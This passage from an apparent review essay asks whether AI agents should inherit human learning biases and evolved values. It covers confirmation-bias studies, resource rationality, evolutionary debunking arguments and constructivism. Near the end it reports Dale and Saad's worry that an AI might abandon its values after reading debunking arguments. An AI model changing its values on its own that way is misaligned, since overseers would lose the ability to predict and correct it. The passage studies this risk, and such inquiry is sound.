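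When learners see only the result of their own choice, the best bias depends on the environment. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated the evolution of 1,000 such learners over 200 generations. In almost every stable environment, evolution favoured those that learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. The exception was the richest environment, where the machines gave rewards 45 and 95 percent of the time. The opposite bias evolved in 64 percent of runs there, because disappointments were rare and so carried more information. People do not seem to adapt this way. Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies in which human learning rates were similar whether rewards were common or rare.

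### Is the bias real?

Human learners may not have this bias. In *Bias or Optimality?*, Godara (2025) simulated an ideal learner, which updates its beliefs as probability theory requires. Its learning rate is the same for good and bad results but shrinks with experience, from a third for the first result to a thirteenth after ten. Godara then fitted the standard model, whose learning rates stay constant, to the ideal learner's choices, and the fitted rates showed a confirmation bias that the learner did not have.

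This happened because the ideal learner switches machines less and less as its estimates settle. A model with constant learning rates can imitate this decline only by giving more weight to results that support the current choice. An engineer who copied the fitted rates into an agent would therefore give it a bias that came from the researcher's model. Godara's result does not show that people learn ideally. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review, finds the asymmetry across contexts and species, but the studies it covers typically rely on learning rates fitted in this way.

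The same doubt applies to *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024), in which Claude v1.3, a language model from 2023, chose between imaginary slot machines. Its fitted learning rate was 0.87 after good surprises and 0.10 after bad ones, a stronger asymmetry than people show. The researchers also trained networks, without any human data, to earn as much as possible on such tasks, and these networks showed a similar pattern.

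Schubert and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be a rational response to the task. If so, it is a poor example of an imported bias, since agents with no human data also developed it. But Schubert and colleagues fitted constant learning rates to their agents, and networks trained like theirs approximate the ideal learner that Godara simulated. The networks' apparent bias may therefore have the same explanation as the ideal learner's.

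### Agents with other limits

Many decisions are too complicated for anyone to work out the best choice, so people rely on shortcuts. Resource rationality is the idea that many biases result from making good use of limited time and computing power. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* as a common framework for human biases. It would also help researchers infer what people want, because it narrows down the errors people are likely to make.

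On this view, an engineer should copy a bias only after checking that the agent has the limitation that the bias compensates for. In the same way, a reward for curiosity can suit a forgetful agent but waste the time of one with a better memory. A robot that always takes the option it values most gains nothing from confirmation bias and may get stuck on a bad option. A robot with noisy decisions could gain from a moderate bias, but the engineer could also make its decisions less noisy. Lefebvre and colleagues similarly suggest that evolution may have given us a stronger bias than we need when we can take our time, because our ancestors often had to decide quickly.

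The argument is weaker for biases in what people value. Researchers can judge a shortcut for choosing slot machines by how much money it wins. They have no such standard for a dislike of outsiders. That dislike may once have helped people survive, but whether an AI should share it is a moral question.

### Are human preferences the right standard?

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask what the evolutionary origins of our values mean for AI. In their example, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they once took a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it.

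Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection shaped what people value by favouring whatever helped them reproduce, whether or not it was right. Philosophers have used such arguments against retribution, selfishness and favouring our own species, and some apply them to all moral values.

This conflicts with one of the main reasons for borrowing human rewards, which is that evolution has already tested them. That test may be evidence that people with these rewards usually avoid catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence that the rewards are good, because people who were cruel to their rivals could also survive and reproduce. Human evolution therefore gives engineers more reason to expect an AI with these rewards to be safe than to expect it to be just.

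If the argument discredits every value, it leaves no way to choose better ones, because any judgement about what should replace them would be suspect too. Dale and Saad accept that the problem of choosing values for AI would then be unsolvable. They also note that it may be more reasonable to reject an argument that discredits so many of our beliefs than to accept its conclusion. Other critics object that the argument would discredit many beliefs that have nothing to do with morality.

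A stronger reply is that evolution could not have led us away from the moral truth, because that truth depends on us. According to the philosopher Sharon Street's constructivism, what is right is whatever would follow from people's own values under a suitable procedure, such as careful reflection. The evolutionary or cultural origins of table manners don't show that we are wrong about them, because manners are whatever people take them to be. If morality works in a similar way, human values are the only possible starting point for an AI.

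Dale and Saad respond that the same doubts could apply to constructivism, which is itself a belief held by evolved minds. They also argue that reflection may lead people to give up a value once they learn where it came from. Suppose someone believes wasting food is always wrong, but would stop believing it if they fully understood why humans evolved to feel that way. By constructivism's own standard, that belief is false.

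So even if Street is right, an engineer cannot directly use the weights measured in a laboratory. The relevant weights are those people would keep after learning where they came from, and no experiment has measured these. The reply still justifies starting from human values and asking people which ones they would disown. This would leave the decision to them rather than to a judge model that labels some of their preferences as errors.

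Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the standard for a different reason. People's preferences change, conflict across contexts and may not fit on a single scale. They propose that an AI should instead follow norms suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these norms. An AI investment adviser would then follow the standards of good advice, which might include warning a client who keeps refusing favourable bets, and would not need its own loss weight. But evolution also shaped the negotiators, and Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments could affect which procedures are fair and whose preferences should count.

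Dale and Saad also worry about how an AI might react to these arguments. An AI that had never seen them in training might abandon its values after reading them, and one that accepted them too readily might give up good values along with bad ones. Because a wrong change could be catastrophic, Dale and Saad would prefer an AI that changes its values too little, as long as people can correct it later.

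They suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. An argument that persuaded one member to abandon its values might not persuade the others, so the parliament would probably not act. They have not tested the idea and acknowledge that it would not suit combat or motorway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.
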